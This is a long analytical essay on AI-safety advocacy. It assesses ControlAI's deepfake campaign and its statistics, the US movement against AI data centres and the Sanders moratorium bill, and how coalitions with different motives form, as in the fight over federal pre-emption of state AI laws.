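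This does not prove that one signature led to the other. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones had worked on technology law for years and might have signed both statements anyway. About half of the legislators who met ControlAI without already supporting its campaign also signed, so supporters of the deepfake ban may have been no easier to persuade than other legislators who agreed to meet. The deepfake campaign may have mainly helped ControlAI identify whom to approach.

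The earlier signatures cast doubt on lgonza's statement that ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts when it began approaching lawmakers directly in December 2024. Dozens of legislators had publicly supported it a few months before. The 22 who signed twice are about 18% of the 125 supporters lgonza counted, so the earlier campaign may partly explain ControlAI's unusually fast recruitment.

There is less evidence about supporters and money. Alfour wrote in 2026 that ControlAI had started with short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise", including those on the 2023 safety summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes. ControlAI stopped running them once it had raised enough for a long campaign on superintelligence. That campaign also began with conventional methods, but Alfour says it was hard to tell what they had achieved, so ControlAI turned to briefing lawmakers directly.

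Alfour does not say how much money the deepfake campaign raised, or from whom. Donors may have been impressed that a small team could sign up dozens of politicians, or they may have cared about extinction from the start. There is also little sign that members of the public joined over deepfakes and stayed. lgonza reports that emails from ControlAI's supporters to legislators increased mainly in the second half of 2025, a year after the deepfake campaign ended, by which time ControlAI was campaigning on extinction. It is unknown whether members of the actors' union or the women's groups came to support a halt.

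### The dispute between Habryka and Alfour

In early 2026 Alfour published an essay that accused AI safety groups of avoiding the subject of extinction. Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that hosts much of the online debate about AI risk, replied that ControlAI's own deepfake campaign had been misleading. Habryka said the campaign had greatly exaggerated the problem of deepfakes, used "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and relied on mood instead of argument. Habryka also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith and mainly wanted to slow AI down. Habryka thought that if AI posed no risk of extinction, the harms of heavily regulating it to stop deepfakes would clearly outweigh the benefits.

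Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone. The campaign page had argued that deepfakes made fraud easier, that people made sexual deepfakes of others without consent, and that a single photo or ten seconds of someone's voice was enough to make a deepfake. Alfour said the fuller case was in ControlAI's report and asked which passages had exaggerated the problem. Alfour also invited Habryka to set out the costs and benefits, saying Habryka had never done so. The argument soon became personal, and neither went through the statistics.

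### Where the numbers came from

ControlAI stated on its campaign page that between 2022 and 2023 deepfake sexual content increased by over 400% and deepfake fraud by 3,000%. FLI used the same two figures.

Miotti and Wasil took the 400% figure from Home Security Heroes, which Euronews (2023) describes as a website that aims to protect people from online identity fraud. The site reported 3,725 new pornographic deepfake videos in 2022 and 21,019 in 2023, an increase of 464%. ControlAI represented the source accurately and rounded the figure down. FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI* later checked other figures from the same report, including a 550% rise in the total number of deepfake videos since 2019. It found evidence to support them but noted that they came from a cybersecurity firm rather than academic researchers.

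Another count found much slower growth. WIRED's *Deepfake Porn Is Out of Control* (2023) reported research by an anonymous analyst who had counted uploads to 35 websites. The analyst found 73,000 videos in 2022 and 113,000 in the first nine months of 2023, an increase of 54%. If uploads continued at that pace, the full-year total would be about 150,000, roughly double that of 2022. The analyst's count for 2022 was about 20 times that of Home Security Heroes, whose report ControlAI relied on, so that report had probably missed most of the videos. ControlAI could have said that more than 100,000 videos had appeared in nine months, which would have made the problem look larger but its growth slower.

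The fraud figure is much weaker. It comes from Onfido (2023), a company that checks people's identities for banks and other businesses. Onfido found 31 times as many deepfakes as in the previous year, which is a 3,000% increase. It did not publish the number of deepfakes, so the increase could have been from 10 to 310 or from 10,000 to 310,000. Onfido announced the figure while launching a new anti-fraud service. It also said that simpler methods accounted for about 80% of the attacks it had seen.

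Which?'s *Scam alert* correctly describes the figure as a rise in attempts at identity fraud. ControlAI called it a rise in "deepfake fraud", which a reader could easily take to mean that 31 times as many people had lost money. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports that Sumsub, another identity-checking company, found only a tenfold increase in deepfakes worldwide over the same period. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, attributes the 3,000% figure to Sumsub and says it applies only to the United States. Its article also reports that deepfakes rose from 0.2% to 2.6% of American identity fraud, a thirteenfold increase from a very small base. Other methods still accounted for more than 97% of such fraud.

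FLI cited a third figure, from the Pew Research Center, that 77% of Americans wanted rules to restrict the creation and use of deepfakes. This appears to come from a 2019 survey, in which 77% wanted steps to restrict altered images and videos meant to mislead people. The survey was about five years old when FLI cited it, and many respondents had probably never seen a deepfake.

Habryka's charge of cherry-picking is therefore fair for the fraud figure and partly fair for the sexual-content figure. Both figures were real, but ControlAI chose very steep growth rates and did not tell the public how little one of them measured.

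### How serious deepfakes turned out to be

A problem can be real even when the numbers used to describe it are misleading. Sippy and colleagues surveyed 1,403 British adults in the last weeks of ControlAI's campaign. On average, 15% said they had come across the harmful kinds of deepfake, such as pornography and scams. More than 90% were concerned that deepfakes could add to child sexual abuse material, spread distrust and manipulate opinion. Only 5.7% remembered seeing a selection of well-known British political deepfakes.

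ControlAI's warnings about elections look weaker in hindsight. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, found no documented case of a fake video deciding a major election in 2024, including those in the United States, India and Britain. Journalists and ordinary users exposed most of the fakes. Raza leaves open whether fake audio has been more effective, because a false recording of a politician circulated just before Slovakia's 2023 election. FLI went further than ControlAI by promoting a staff member's article under the title *Humanity is one convincing deepfake away from a global catastrophe*.

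The warnings about sexual abuse and fraud have held up far better. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material online, assessed 13 AI-made videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. This is also a huge increase from a small base, but here the base is known, and the 2025 number is bad enough by itself. In South Korea, a 2024 scandal over sexual deepfakes affected more than 500 schools. The same year, an employee of the engineering company Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were fakes. Someone who had never thought about extinction could reasonably have campaigned against deepfakes because of these harms.

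### What ControlAI told different audiences

On 31 January 2024 ControlAI told the public that no laws effectively limited the production and spread of deepfakes. According to The Independent's *Rishi Sunak urged to close legal loophole on deepfake pornography*, sharing pornographic deepfakes without consent became illegal in Britain the same day. The word "effectively" makes ControlAI's claim easier to defend, but the claim did not tell readers that the new offence existed. The statement that legislators signed was more careful and acknowledged that existing law slowed the sharing of sexual images. Miotti and Wasil's paper discussed the offence. People who read only the campaign page therefore got the least accurate account of the law.

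The deepfake page also left out extinction, as did the statement that legislators signed. Yet in October 2023 Miotti and Wasil had published a paper on policies to prevent extinction from advanced AI. They cited it at the end of their deepfake paper, where they wrote of "putting in place guardrails and processes that can protect society" from later threats. ControlAI had also talked about extinction in other campaigns. Legislators could easily have learned that extinction was the organisation's main concern by looking it up, but they had no reason to suspect this if they read only the statement.

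A group can want to regulate developers without having a hidden motive. Sophie Maddocks, who studies online sexual abuse, told WIRED that making the technology harder to access would help a great deal. The proposed duty on compute providers is better support for Habryka's guess. As Miotti and Wasil acknowledge, people can also make deepfakes on their own computers, so checks on cloud customers would miss many of them. Such checks would be far more useful for regulating leading AI models, which nobody can train at home. This suggests that ControlAI had wider aims when it wrote the proposal, though it could also have cared about the victims.

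In a reply to the critic who had examined ControlAI's list of supporters, Alfour wrote that many people would find it dishonest for someone who believes in extinction risk and works on AI policy not to make that belief abundantly clear. ControlAI's deepfake page does not meet that standard. Alfour came close to conceding this by citing the deepfake campaign as an example of the kind of work ControlAI had given up. The critic, who thought campaigns on current issues often lead to dishonest scaremongering, was glad ControlAI had stopped.

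### Who changed the law

Britain has since made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. Parliament created the offence in 2025, and it took effect in early 2026. In December 2025 ministers also promised to ban "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nude images.

In *The rise of AI 'porn'*, Rodgers describes the people who pressed for the British offence. One victim, who uses the name Jodie, found that her best friend had asked strangers to make pornographic images of her. The police treated the abusive captions, rather than the images, as the crime. Baroness Owen introduced a bill in the House of Lords, and Clare McGlynn, a law professor who had studied online abuse for a decade, helped draft it. Rodgers does not mention ControlAI. Owen had signed its statement, so ControlAI may have helped in ways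 a journalist would not see. But Labour had proposed its own amendment on creating deepfakes in early 2024 and then promised action in its manifesto. Owen said victims had been asking why the new government had not acted on that promise sooner.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act became law in May 2025. The law makes it a federal crime to publish real or fake intimate images without consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Teenage victims campaigned for it, including Francesca Mani, whom Miotti and Wasil had quoted when she was 15. The act puts no duty on the companies that develop AI models.

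Neither law includes the liability for developers and compute providers that set ControlAI's and FLI's proposals apart, which suggests that their campaigns did not shape the laws. Victims and their allies had been asking for the parts that did pass, and ControlAI and FLI can claim little, if any, credit for those.

The EU came nearer to the campaigners' proposal when it added a ban on nudification apps to its AI Act. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Act's bans apply to selling a prohibited system as well as using it, so companies that supply such apps can now break the law even if somebody else makes the images. FLI had urged European governments in February 2024 to make companies criminally liable for pornographic deepfakes. But the EU agreed on the ban only after the Grok scandal of early 2026, which explains the timing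 much better than a campaign that had ended in June 2024.

The closure of MrDeepFakes in 2025 also gives some support to the idea of acting against suppliers. The large site, which Miotti and Wasil had singled out, closed after a company it depended on stopped serving it. Nude generators have been harder to remove. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found them as entrenched as ever two years after the first cases in schools.

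The European ban came with a setback for groups whose primary goal is to control advanced AI. The EU passed it in an amendment that also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028. Politicians who voted for the amendment could tell worried parents that they had made AI law stricter, and tell companies that they had more time to comply.

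## Joining an existing movement: the data-centre case

ControlAI wrote its own demands when it campaigned against deepfakes, but a group that campaigns against data centres in the United States will be joining people who already have their own demands. Residents want to stop a particular data centre, environmental organisations want to stop all new ones, and some members of Congress want a pause until the government has regulated AI. A group that fears human extinction from AI would have little say over what these people tell the public or when they decide they have won.

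### How large the movement is

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area in March 2026, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Most Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed the data centre, though Democrats felt more strongly.

Other pollsters got lower figures. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), half of Americans opposed a data centre within three miles of their home in October, up from 28% in January. Rasmussen Reports published *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* in late November. Politico's January figure was less than half of what Gallup found two months later, so the share seems to depend heavily on the question. The rise in Politico's polling is better evidence that opinion has changed.

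Local organising has also grown quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, citing Data Center Watch, a research firm that sells reports on the subject. According to the firm's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives 45 projects and $68 billion for the next three months. These totals combine abandoned projects with ones that may simply open late, so they are a poor measure of how much computing power the companies lost.

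The Stop Data Centers Coalition, launched in June 2026, unites many of the local campaigns behind a call for no new data centres anywhere in the country. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that more than 500 organisations support it, compared with about 230 that had signed a letter to Congress in late 2025. The coalition claims members in every state, though ZNetwork counted 47 states. The eight groups that Food & Water Watch lists on the coordinating committee include Third Act, Green Latinos and Pennsylvania Physicians for Social Responsibility, and none of the eight works mainly on extinction risk.

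The movement has won most often in local government. Campaigners in North Carolina have helped pass at least 17 local moratoria (temporary bans), and Seattle became the largest American city to adopt one. State-level wins have been harder. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium in June, and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) links to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the first statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" (very large) data centres.

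### What the moratorium bill would do

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. It is a different bill from the one Sanders and Casar introduced in September to ban superintelligence. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws that meet these conditions:

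- The federal government reviews AI products before release and approves only those that are safe and do not threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and the government has policies to prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only if the affected communities can reject them.

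One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly, so a company could not argue in court that Congress had already done enough to end it. The ban on upgrades would probably stop companies from installing large numbers of newer chips in buildings they already own. The bill would prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws.

Some of the bill's reasons match those of groups that fear extinction. It cites Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction, FLI's 2023 letter and a later call to prohibit superintelligence. But job loss gets more space. Of the ten people in the opening list of warnings, six are included for predictions or plans about replacing workers, and only Hinton gives odds of extinction. The bill's reasons do not include water, which many residents care about most.

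Like any rule about releases, the safety condition would still let a company train a dangerous model in an existing data centre and use it privately. Someone who wants to halt superintelligence would therefore need a second law or a stricter version of this one.

Neither version has got far. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows that the Senate bill was referred to the Commerce Committee and the House bill to two committees. On 17 November, House Democrats were still urging their colleagues to pass the legislation at an event Food & Water Watch hosted outside the Capitol. This Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bills in the next one.

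Supporters of a moratorium will have more powerful allies in the new Congress. The Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) describes data centres as a major issue in the November elections, which gave Democrats control of both houses. Jim McGovern, an original cosponsor of the moratorium bill, is the senior Democrat on the committee that decides which bills reach the House floor. Some Republicans are interested too. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Senator Hawley called for a moratorium and urged his party to act on data centres before it lost its majority. But President Trump's administration wants more data centres, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

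### Whether blocked sites slow the most advanced AI

Andy Masley, a writer who fears advanced AI, has become the best-known critic of the movement's environmental claims. He argues that data centres for training models mostly need power and empty land, of which the United States has plenty. When one county rejects a project, others usually compete for it, so the company can often build elsewhere. Masley thinks this is why the big AI companies seldom bother to fight.

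Masley also distinguishes training new models from answering users. The most advanced training takes place on perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. On his account, residents mostly block data centres that would have served customers, which makes AI slower and more expensive for the public while the training that worries him continues. This may understate the campaigns' effect on training, because many chips can do both kinds of work, and a company short of computing power for paying customers might have to take some from training.

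Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if none of the blocked data centres were built elsewhere. Multiplying by 50 states gives 250 to 500 hours, or between ten days and three weeks. A national ban would probably cause a longer delay, because companies that lose a few data centres can protect training by cutting less valuable work, but they would eventually run out of other work to cut if all construction stopped. Masley accepts that a national moratorium with strict export controls, both of which are in the Sanders bill, might be good policy and could prove him wrong about the movement.

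In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue that local campaigns do best against speculative, early-stage proposals that might never have gone ahead. In Saline township, Michigan, officials voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let construction begin.

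A Dutch case shows that residents can sometimes defeat a rich company even when its plans are advanced. In 2021 Meta wanted to build a 200-megawatt data centre outside Zeewolde, a town of about 22,000, and the council approved it. According to ZNetwork, opponents then won a majority at the next local election, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed, and Meta gave up in July 2022. The government later confined the largest data centres to two sites. Zeewolde's campaigners had allies who could withhold the land, whereas Saline's officials had only a vote that the developers could challenge in court. The defeat did not stop Meta from expanding elsewhere. According to the Sanders bill, a Meta data centre under construction in Louisiana is the size of Manhattan.

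Ireland's experience also suggests that a regional pause may not halt growth. The grid operator paused new data-centre connections around Dublin from 2021 until December 2025 because it feared blackouts. By the end of the pause, data centres used 23% of the country's electricity, up from 5% a decade earlier.

For a group that fears extinction, the main value of a local victory is political. Food & Water Watch credits its movement with persuading Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez to propose a national law. If local fights do lead to national legislation, Masley's exception gives a group worried about extinction a reason to help.

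Masley worries that if voters come to see a ban on data centres as the toughest position on AI, a politician could support one, take the credit and feel no need to regulate the models. He admits that he is unsure about this. The Sanders bill partly addresses the worry because it ties the end of its moratorium to a safety law, but a state's one-year ban on construction sets no conditions on how companies train AI.

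Schneier and Sanders also think data centres can distract the public, but from the wealth and political power of AI companies, which they want voters to confront. They regard debate about superintelligence as hyperbole. A group that fears extinction could agree with them that data centres are a distraction and still disagree about almost everything the public should discuss instead.

Opposing data centres could also make AI less safe. Masley points out that a few enormous campuses are easy to find, so a government can monitor them more easily. If local opposition pushes companies towards many smaller sites, or towards other countries, regulators may find it harder to know who is training what.

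### Whether the environmental claims are true

Data centres use a small share of America's water and a larger share of its electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they consumed about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and would need between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. It also estimated that they used about 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, or some 48 million gallons a day.

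WIRED reported that the United States has about 16,000 golf courses, each of which can use between 100,000 and 2 million gallons of water a day. Even at the low figure, that comes to 1.6 billion gallons a day, more than 30 times what the data centres used on site. Data-centre construction since 2023 has surely narrowed the gap, but nowhere near closed it.

Most of a data centre's water footprint comes from the power stations that supply it. Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint* cites a Bank of America estimate that puts their share at roughly 75%. Jonathan Koomey, who researches computing and energy, doubts that this water belongs in the total, because people rarely count it for other industries. Campaigners who count it for data centres should at least count it for whatever they compare them with.

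Data centres can use a small share of a country's water and still seriously burden one town. A Google data centre in Iowa used about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024, more than any of the company's others and roughly what 30,000 Americans use at home. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, told WIRED that water was not a nationwide crisis but would be "a big problem" where supplies were already under stress. In Uruguay, according to ZNetwork, campaigners went to court and learned that Google planned to use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day during a severe shortage. Google then made the project smaller and dropped water cooling.

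Masley's best-known correction concerns a similar case in Chile. In the book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a proposed Google data centre near Santiago could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. The figure was about a thousand times too high because Hao had misunderstood a unit. She acknowledged the error and thanked Masley. But WIRED pointed out that, even after the correction, the water requested for the data centre exceeded what all the town's residents used, in a country that had been in drought for nearly 15 years. A Chilean court ordered Google to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer, and Google halted the project.

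Other claims are weak even locally, because they concern a single person's use of a chatbot. *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) discusses the popular claim that one question to a chatbot uses a bottle of water. Masley says the researcher behind it now believes that current models use about 30 times less. He estimates that someone would have to ask 200 to 1,000 questions to raise their water use and carbon emissions by 1%. He also traces the idea that training is exceptionally dirty to a 2019 study that compared the emissions from one model with those of five cars over their lifetimes. Later research found that the study's figure was about 90 times too high for that model, but newspapers barely covered the correction.

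The companies share some of the blame for bad numbers. Many use secrecy agreements to hide basic facts about their projects, and a city in Oregon fought a newspaper in court for months to avoid revealing how much water a Google data centre used. Sam Altman said an average ChatGPT query uses about one-fifteenth of a teaspoon of water, but he did not define "average" or say whether the figure included training.

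Claims about electricity bills are harder to dismiss. When a utility builds new lines or power stations for a data centre, other customers may pay for part of them, depending on local rules. Schneier and Sanders, however, attribute recent price rises mainly to the war between the United States and Iran. Cooling with water generally needs less power than cooling with air, so a developer who uses less water to satisfy residents may put more strain on the grid.

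An organiser can avoid most of these mistakes by using figures for the particular site instead of a national claim like "AI is draining America's water", which is false. Neighbours can check a claim like "This building would take a tenth of our town's water" against the planning application, if the developer has disclosed the number.

### Whether the new allies want the same thing

Gallup asked opponents of local data centres to explain their position in their own words. Half mentioned resource use, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution. About a fifth worried about local quality of life, and a similar share about costs. AI itself accounted for most of the remaining answers. Masley likewise concludes from a survey by the news site Heatmap that very few opponents gave reasons that someone in AI safety would recognise as their own.

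People do not always state their deepest reasons, though. Some of Masley's readers replied that talking about water is a respectable way to express distrust of technology companies, anger about secret deals, or a feeling that outsiders are exploiting their town. Sarah Porter, who directs a water policy centre at Arizona State University, told Axios that worries about water were largely a "substitute" for worries about the industry. If she is right, people's objections to data centres may have more to do with AI than their answers to Gallup suggest.

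The settlement people would accept is a better guide to what they want than the reasons they give. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reported that support for statewide moratoria softened if companies promised to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have already cosponsored a bill that would make data centres get their own power supply, so that households would not pay for it. Such a law could satisfy many residents without preventing any AI training runs.

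Residents can also win in ways that have nothing to do with AI. After campaigners defeated a data centre in New Brunswick, New Jersey, officials moved ahead with plans for a public park. This was a good result for the campaigners, but a group that wants a halt to superintelligence gained at most some new contacts.

But some opponents would not be satisfied if the building went somewhere else. Food & Water Watch cites Heatmap surveys in which 70% of people opposed a data centre near their home and 61% supported a nationwide moratorium. People who would accept the building in the next state have no obvious reason to support a nationwide moratorium. Many of the 61% may still care only about water and bills, and some would drop their support if companies covered those costs. Even so, the Sanders bill proposes something that most people surveyed already say they want.

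A group that joins the movement needs to know what its allies want to achieve. Some will stop campaigning when their council rejects the project, and others will continue until Congress acts. "No new data centres" could become the slogan of a conflationary alliance, whose members use the same words to mean different things.

### Joining, staying silent or correcting

Those in favour of joining the movement emphasise how many opportunities data centres offer for campaigning. Every project needs permits, and elected officials have to approve or reject them in public, which gives residents a deadline and someone to persuade. ZNetwork quotes an environmental campaigner who says the issue is rousing people who had never taken a public stand. Social Change Lab also found that environmental harm was the best argument for getting people to act, which supports their case.

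A group that joins an existing movement doesn't have to repeat every claim its allies make, but it does have to decide what to do when an ally is wrong. One advocate of a mass movement for AI safety thinks that publicly correcting mistaken claims about water does the cause more harm than good, because people hear another lecture from the educated and stop listening. The advocate doesn't rule out corrections, but thinks anyone who makes one should also acknowledge what the residents have right, such as that companies build in places they care little about and follow very few rules.

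Masley thinks that staying silent about the movement is a mistake, but that endorsing it would be a worse one. He considers the movement neutral to somewhat harmful for AI safety, though he holds this view loosely. People who warn about extinction already ask the public to believe something extraordinary. If they also repeat a false statistic that anyone can look up, a careful listener has reason to doubt their other claims. He adds that false claims attract supporters who do not check facts, which is a poor basis for a movement that has to make difficult judgements about an uncertain future.

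His other objection, which is specific to AI, is that a campaign calling it a wasteful toy would make it harder to persuade the same people that it is dangerously capable. Many people who think AI wastes water also think it is useless, and someone who refuses to try a chatbot on environmental grounds will not see how quickly the models are improving.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Masley does not want to shun people who believe the false statistics, and says that most AI safety groups he knows will patiently explain the problem if someone asks. He exempts Senator Sanders from his criticism because Sanders mostly argues from the risks of AI. The advocate and Masley could both support an organiser who goes to a council meeting, says nothing about national water use, and asks why the developer made officials sign a secrecy agreement. They would disagree about what to do if a neighbour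 then said that each question to ChatGPT uses a bottle of water. Masley would want the organiser to correct the neighbour, while the advocate would worry about how the correction sounded.

The main AI risk groups have mostly stayed out of fights over individual sites. Alexander McCoy of Humans First has said that data centres bring people to protests, but the group does not appear to have led a campaign against one. ControlAI's kill-switch amendment assumes that data centres will exist and that the government should be able to control them. Joining the movement would also be hard to reconcile with Miotti's wish to avoid strengthening a general coalition against technology.

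PauseAI has come closest, through its London march with Pull the Plug in February 2026. Global Action Plan, a British environmental charity, covered the march alongside local protests against data centres, including one in North Ockenden, on the edge of London, where a developer wants to build a 600-megawatt site. PauseAI said the marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause, while Global Action Plan said they wanted the government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and decide what to do about AI. Both accounts may be accurate, because several groups organised the march, but a minister who read only one would have learned of only one demand.

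### Comparing a march with a petition

People who favour joining sometimes compare that march, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in Pennsylvania that gathered more than 1,800 signatures. One figure counts marchers and the other counts signatures, so the comparison doesn't show that a single local dispute can mobilise six times as many people as the fear of extinction can in a capital city. People also tend to cite the petition figure without a source that would show who signed it or over what period.

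Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* estimated that the march had 300 people at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly afterwards. The peak figure includes only those present at one moment. A petition gathers names for as long as it stays open, whereas marchers have to be free on a particular Saturday, give up most of the day and perhaps pay a train fare.

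The people involved also had different things at stake. Someone who lives near a proposed data centre may fear noise, higher bills or a fall in the value of their home, and a local council may be able to block the project. No council can grant what the marchers in London wanted, and not all of them were marching because they feared extinction, since Pull the Plug had helped to organise the march.

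Comparing emails with emails would be fairer. Seattle's council received more than 96,000 before it adopted its moratorium. The council has nine members, so if everyone who wrote emailed each member separately, about 10,700 people wrote. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent legislators a little over 10,000 emails. Even on this cautious count, about as many people wrote about data centres in one city as there were emails about extinction in all of Britain. So the data-centre movement is probably much better at getting people to act, as those who cite the petition believe, although Seattle's residents were writing to people who could give them what they asked for.

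A group worried about extinction would still need to know how many opponents of data centres also want a halt to superintelligence. If all 300 marchers wanted a halt, the Pennsylvania petition would have reached as many supporters of one if a sixth of its 1,800 signatories agreed. Handbrake could test this by standing outside a meeting about a data centre with two petitions, one against the building and one for the licence it wants, and counting how many people sign both.

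## Building a coalition whose members have different reasons

Many of the people at that meeting would sign only one of Handbrake's petitions. They can still campaign together in a coalition if they agree on enough to act. How much they have to agree on depends on their goal. Members can oppose a bill for different reasons, but they have to agree on the wording of a bill they want to pass.

### How movements link their causes

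Sociologists call a way of presenting an issue a *frame*. It identifies the problem, who is to blame and what should be done. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) examines how movements connect their own frames with those of the people they hope to recruit. Drawing on fieldwork on two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood campaigns, it identifies four processes, which *Framing and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) defines.

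*Bridging* links compatible frames whose supporters have never organised together. Humans First does this by having Alexander McCoy recruit on the left and Amy Kremer on the right, since many people on both sides already distrust technology companies. *Amplification* strengthens a value that people already hold. When the Senate voted to protect state AI laws in 2025, Senator Ed Markey appealed to the widely held belief that children deserve protection, saying Congress would "not sell out our kids and local communities" (Route Fifty, *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, 2025).

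*Extension* widens a group's frame to include things potential supporters care about, as FLI did when it ran ads about jobs, family and children. *Transformation* changes how people understand the issue. When a PauseAI volunteer starts with AI that writes emails and ends with machines nobody can control, they are asking the listener to stop thinking of AI as an office tool.

Groups that want a broad coalition usually rely on frame extension, which means widening their message to include the concerns of potential supporters. This often causes trouble, and Benford and Snow cite studies in which it led to quarrels within movements over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. In the American labour movement of 1866 to 1886, members widened the message themselves, and their leaders disliked the result. A group that invites parents and illustrators to join should expect them to change its message.

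German researchers Gerhards and Rucht studied campaigns in West Germany in the late 1980s, including one against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund that drew in peace, ecology, women's and labour groups. They proposed that a frame covering more problems can mobilise more kinds of people, but only if campaigners can plausibly connect the problems. McCoy connects job loss and the race to superintelligence by blaming both on a few unaccountable executives. A town's water supply is harder to connect with human extinction, except by pointing out that the same companies are involved.

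This research is better at describing coalitions than at predicting them, because few of the studies cover failed attempts. An organiser therefore cannot use it to estimate how often extension works.

### Agreeing on a word

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, introduced the term *conflationary alliance* in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). Between 2008 and 2018, Critch asked roughly thirty people what they meant by "consciousness" and got 17 different kinds of answer. Some meant the ability to examine their own thoughts. Others meant a sense of purpose, the feeling of being awake, or knowing where their limbs were. Almost all of them valued whatever they had described, and most were surprised by other people's answers. They could all agree that conscious beings deserve protection because each meant something different by "conscious".

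Critch reported the interviews from memory and had spoken mostly to academics, so the numbers are rough, but the mechanism is easy to recognise. A word with more meanings can attract a larger alliance, whose members have a reason not to define it because a definition would split them into factions.

In *Conflationary Alliances*, an introduction to a series of posts on the subject, Critch suggests that "safety" may be another such word. Suppose Handbrake, a parents' group and a trade union campaign together for "safe AI" without noticing that they mean different things by it. The parents want chatbots that will not encourage a child to self-harm, the union wants secure jobs, and Handbrake wants no superintelligence. They discover the disagreement only when the government publishes a Safe AI Bill that consists entirely of age checks. The parents are delighted, the union feels cheated, and Handbrake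 has to decide whether to attack a bill the parents are celebrating.

Members of an alliance can have different reasons without the alliance being conflationary. If all three groups want a licence for very large models, and each knows why the others want it, a bill that creates the licence will satisfy all of them. Critch's own rule is to build an alliance on an ambiguous word only if he is willing to tell the members that they mean different things by it. An organiser could follow this rule at the first meeting by asking each group to describe a law it would count as a victory.

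### Opposing a federal override of state laws

The largest American coalition on AI to date formed to oppose *pre-emption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Route Fifty reported that under the Senate's version, states that enforced their AI laws risked losing federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure.

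Inside Privacy lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the moratorium's opponents. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media also opposed it, as did PauseAI US and other groups concerned about extinction. Two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, supported it, along with companies including Microsoft and Meta. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the measure as the companies' top priority.

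Opponents of the moratorium on state AI regulation never had to agree on why state laws mattered. The Markup (2025) reported that the Republicans who broke with their party variously feared deepfakes, lost jobs and interference with states' rights. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene threatened to vote against the entire budget bill if the moratorium stayed in it, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025).

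Child safety came closest to being a shared reason. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, argued that the moratorium would undermine state laws that protect children online. She negotiated a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted some state laws. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said the compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The deal collapsed quickly, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). News of it was still circulating on 30 June, but by that night Blackburn was a lead sponsor of an amendment to remove the moratorium, along with Cantwell, Markey and the Republican Susan Collins.

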